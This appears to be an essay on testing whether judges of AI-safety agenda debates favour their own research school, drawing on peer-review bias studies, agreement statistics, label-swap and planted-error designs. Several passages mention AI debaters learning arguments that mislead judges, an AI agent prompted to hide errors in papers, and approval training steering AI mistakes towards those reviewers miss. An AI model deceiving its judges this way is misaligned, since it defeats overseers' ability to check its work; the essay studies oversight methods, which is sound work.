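In the 1970s, behaviourist psychologists and their critics disagreed about whether rewards can backfire. The critics thought that a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles when the prizes stop. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) wrote up a fictitious experiment on this question and asked 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist journal to referee it. He received 67 reviews.

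All the referees read the same introduction and methods. In one version, the rewarded children stayed more interested than children who had played with the puzzles without prizes. In another, Mahoney exchanged the labels on those two curves, so that the result went against behaviourism. A third version had no results at all. These are the average ratings, from 0 to 6:

| | Result for behaviourism | Result against it | No results |
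|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The last row concerns a typing mistake in the description of the experiment, which had eight children divided into groups of three, an impossible split. From the percentages, 3 of the 12 referees who saw a welcome result noticed the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw an unwelcome one.

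This row is more troubling than the ratings. The arithmetic was wrong whichever result followed it, yet most referees who liked the result missed the error. The ratings are easier to defend, because a referee with good reason to believe rewards are effective could suspect the methods of an experiment that found the opposite.

The two groups were small, and Mahoney inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for. He also had no referees who were critics of behaviourism, so he couldn't show that they would have reversed the ratings. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, surveyed practising scientists on both sides of a controversy and found that they judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs.

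Referees may also prefer positive findings of any kind. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), published by the science editors' association EASE, summarises a trial in which Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored the positive version's methods higher. In a debate over agendas, this bias could look like loyalty to a school if that school's agendas report more positive results.

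The effect may be smaller than these studies suggest. *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results*, an article in *Discover* magazine, describes a later, preregistered field experiment with dummy submissions. The experiment found a preference for significant results, but not a huge one. According to the article, the few earlier studies of this kind had generally found larger effects.

### Schools of thought in real reviews

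Travis and Collins (1991) observed committees awarding research grants at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. They argued that favouritism towards people who think alike, which they called cognitive particularism, matters more for the direction of science than favouritism towards friends. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) recounts one of these discussions, in which a committee member asked for more referee reports on a proposal because all the referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society". Such remarks show that committee members took account of a referee's camp, but they don't show how much a camp changes a score.

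Teplitskiy and colleagues tried to measure this with reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. They counted how many steps of co-authorship separated each reviewer from the authors. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, those one step closer scored it about 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale. Using their model, they estimate that the authors' co-authors have a 7.1% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

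Favours between friends don't fully explain this pattern. Co-authors of co-authors also gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, by roughly 0.09 points, though neither group had much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore think people who work near one another tend to share views on contested scientific questions. Neuroscientists, for example, disagree about how far findings in mice apply to humans. Alignment researchers similarly disagree about whether findings on current models carry over to stronger ones.

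However, the study recorded co-authorship, not what the reviewers believed. Reviewers could also see the authors' names. The effect was small compared with other differences between reviewers, since closeness and the control variables explained less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript. Teplitskiy and colleagues could detect it because they had about 9,000 usable first-round reviews.

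A test for agenda debates should allow for judges who are harder on their own school. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a literature review, cites two studies in which reviewers were stricter on topics close to their own. Those studies concern topics rather than schools, but the same could hold for schools, since specialists may well know the weak points of their own approach best.

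### Agreement within and between schools

Low agreement between judges from different schools suggests a split between the schools only if judges from the same school agree more often. If same-school and cross-school pairs both agree on only 52% of the transcripts, the verdicts are mostly noise, and changing the schools on the panel would make little difference.

Organisers therefore need to compare agreement within schools with agreement between them. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of comparison for people who rate chatbot conversations and social media posts. If a group's members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, the ratings show little or no effect of group membership. If agreement is low both within and between groups, the task is probably hard for everyone.

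To see what the difference measures, suppose that a randomly chosen judge from school A votes for agenda X with probability a, and one from school B does so with probability b. Averaged over the two schools, two judges from the same school agree with probability

within = ½[a² + (1 − a)² + b² + (1 − b)²],

and two judges from different schools agree with probability

between = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

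Subtracting one from the other leaves

within − between = (a − b)².

Over many debates, the gap in agreement is the average of this square. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, as in the jury example, agreement is 68% within schools and 32% between them, a gap of 36 points. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the gap is only 4 points, although one school is 50% more likely than the other to vote for X. A difference between schools can therefore matter to a jury even when the gap in agreement is small.

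The square also does not show the direction of the effect. The gap is the same whether judges favour their own school's agenda or are especially hard on it, so organisers also have to look at the votes.

### How many debates and judges the test needs

Suppose organisers run 60 debates. For each one, they recruit a pair of judges from the same school and a separate pair from different schools, and nobody judges more than one debate. The same-school pairs agree in 70% of debates and the mixed pairs in 50%. The standard error of the 20-point difference is

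√(0.7 × 0.3/60 + 0.5 × 0.5/60) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points, so the difference is just detectable. If the true gap is 20 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 90 debates. A gap of 10 points, between 70% and 60%, would take about 350.

Sixty debates with four judges each would need 240 people, so organisers would probably ask the same judges to read many transcripts. The verdicts are then no longer independent, and the formula above gives too much certainty. Prabhakaran and colleagues deal with this by using a permutation test. For agenda debates, it would work as follows:

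1. Calculate the gap between within-school and between-school agreement.
2. Shuffle the school labels among the judges, leaving each judge's verdicts as they were, and calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often a random grouping produces a gap at least as large as the real one.

If fewer than 5% of the random groupings show a gap in verdicts as large as the one between the schools, the schools probably differ. But there are only ten ways to split six judges into two groups of three, so with three judges from each school the result can never be rarer than 1 in 10, however many debates they judge. Four judges from each school allow 35 groupings, which is barely enough to get below 5%. Recruiting more judges can therefore be more useful than running more debates.

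Organisers should assign judges to schools before the test, by asking about their standards and forecasts instead of where they work. Assigning judges to the wrong school shrinks the measured gap. If one judge in ten in each group belongs to the other school, a true gap of 20 points shows up as about 13. Organisers can also regroup the same judges by employer or years of experience. If a different grouping produces a larger gap, school may not be the best explanation for the disagreement.

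Judges should vote before they see anyone else's verdict. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes an experiment in which medical school faculty saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Nearly half changed their own scores, and all but one of about 185 changes were towards the scores they had been shown.

Judges should also vote before reading the debate, so that organisers can see whether the debate narrowed the gap between schools. A large gap after the debate doesn't show which school judged badly, because one of them may be right.

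### Why noise can hide the effect of school

When judges from the same school rarely agree, there is little room for judges from different schools to agree less. If agreement within schools averages W, agreement between them can't fall below 1 − W in the model above, so the gap is at most

W − (1 − W) = 2W − 1.

This limit is kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, and the gap reaches it only when the schools have exactly opposite preferences. With the 53% agreement that Baig and colleagues found before discussion, the gap could be at most 6 points, and organisers would need about 1,100 debates for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. With the 68% agreement they found for confident judgments after discussion, the gap could be as large as 36 points.

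Evidence from peer review suggests that 70% agreement within a school may be hard to achieve. Mahoney's referees all came from one school, but their agreement was only 0.30 for recommendations and 0.03 for methodology, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The referees had expected about 0.7 for both. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, reports that rerunning one funding competition would be very unlikely to produce the same winners, because chance affects who reviews what and how reviewers score.

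A test that finds no gap is therefore reassuring only when agreement within schools is well above chance. Otherwise, the organisers should first reduce the noise by giving judges more time, asking a clearer question, or averaging the verdicts of several judges from each school.

Low agreement causes a similar problem when organisers test whether an AI model can replace human judges. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test that becomes more lenient as the humans disagree more. In its simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed below that level. The paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In other simulations with two groups of raters, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. An AI judge for agenda debates would therefore need a separate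 test against each school.

### Swapping the label

If verdicts differ by school, judges may be responding to the arguments or merely to whose agenda it is. Organisers can test this by attributing the same argument to different sources. For example, half the judges from each school could read that the honesty agenda came from an AI company's safety team, and the other half that it came from MIRI. If 70% of prosaic judges support it under the company's name and 50% under MIRI's, the attribution changes their support by 20 percentage points.

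Labels can affect reviewers even when the work is the same. *Prior and Prejudice* reports an experiment in which novice conference reviewers were biased against papers labeled as rejected by another venue.

Finding no label effect would not show that the judge's school has no influence on verdicts. A judge who reads about a sharp left turn can guess which school the argument comes from, and may object to the idea no matter who proposes it. Teplitskiy and colleagues note that experiments that hid authors' names from reviewers have not consistently found even small effects. Reviewers may have guessed the names, or the names may not have mattered much. A label effect isn't always a mistake, since a team's record can be evidence about whether it will carry out a project well.

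Organisers could also copy Mahoney's design more closely by keeping an experiment's methods the same and reversing which agenda its result supports. The judges would rate only the methods. If prosaic and agent foundations judges each rated the methods higher when the result favoured their own school's agenda, this would suggest that they adjust their standards to suit the conclusion. However, as with Mahoney's behaviourists, some extra suspicion of a surprising result is reasonable.

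Mahoney suggested that referees assess relevance and methods before they see any results. Judges of agenda debates could likewise commit to an assessment of an experiment's design before learning which side its results support. This would prevent them from changing their standards afterwards, but different schools could still have different standards.

### Planting a flaw

Organisers can insert errors that any competent judge should recognise, such as a misquoted result or a total that doesn't match its table. The errors should be equally serious in arguments for each school's agenda. If judges from school A catch 70% of the errors in arguments for school B's agenda but only 30% of those in arguments for their own, they are checking friendly arguments less carefully. This seems to have happened by accident in Mahoney's experiment.

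Some transcripts should have no planted error, because a judge who objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Organisers also have to decide whether the opposing debater points out the error. The test measures whether judges accept a correct objection if it does, and whether they notice errors without help if it doesn't. Both versions are useful, since a trained opponent may learn to attack something other than the error.

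Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers. Another team tries to find them with AI help, and the researchers record which kinds of error that team misses. Organisers could have each school of judges search the same collection. An error that both schools miss would reveal a shared weakness, which comparing agreement within and between schools can't detect.

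Both schools must recognise a planted error as an error, so planted errors can't test whether judges notice a doubtful premise that their whole school accepts. They are also limited to errors that somebody has already thought of. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Judges' success at catching planted errors before the debaters are trained is therefore weak evidence of how they will handle the arguments that trained debaters find.

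### Using finished research

None of these checks measures whether a verdict was right. For that, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the AI models' knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends. Organisers could give the debaters two proposals from before the work began, have them argue over which would succeed, then compare the verdict with what happened. The judges must not know the results either. Alignment researchers may have heard about them from colleagues, so unpublished work is safer.

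Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, because more finished research is then available. In agenda debates, however, weaker debaters may not find the arguments that stronger ones would use to mislead a judge. They further propose using tasks that experts find easy and other people find hard, with the experts' answers as the standard. This could show whether a debate helps outsiders judge technical claims, but not which school is right about an agenda, because the experts themselves disagree about that.

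Finished research at least lets organisers detect cases where judges from both schools agreed but were wrong, such as when they confidently backed a project that failed. But, as with the honesty agenda, a project can meet its own goals without convincing both schools that it helps to solve alignment.

The most serious difficulty is that some kinds of research produce results much sooner than others. Suppose 60% of prosaic projects yield a checkable result within two years, but only 5% of theoretical ones do. Organisers pair a prosaic project with a theoretical one, keep the pairs in which exactly one yielded a result, and score judges on whether they picked that one. A judge who always picked the prosaic project would be right about 97% of the time without reading the debate. Choosing judges by this score would fill the panel with people from the prosaic school.

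Comparing only projects of the same kind would remove this advantage. Organisers could ask judges which of two experiments worked, or which of two mathematical approaches led to a proof, and report the scores separately. They would learn which judges are good at predicting progress within each kind of work, but not which ones are good at choosing between kinds. And if a theory is meant to prevent failures that appear only in AI far more capable than people, no research finished so far can show whether the judges who supported it were right.
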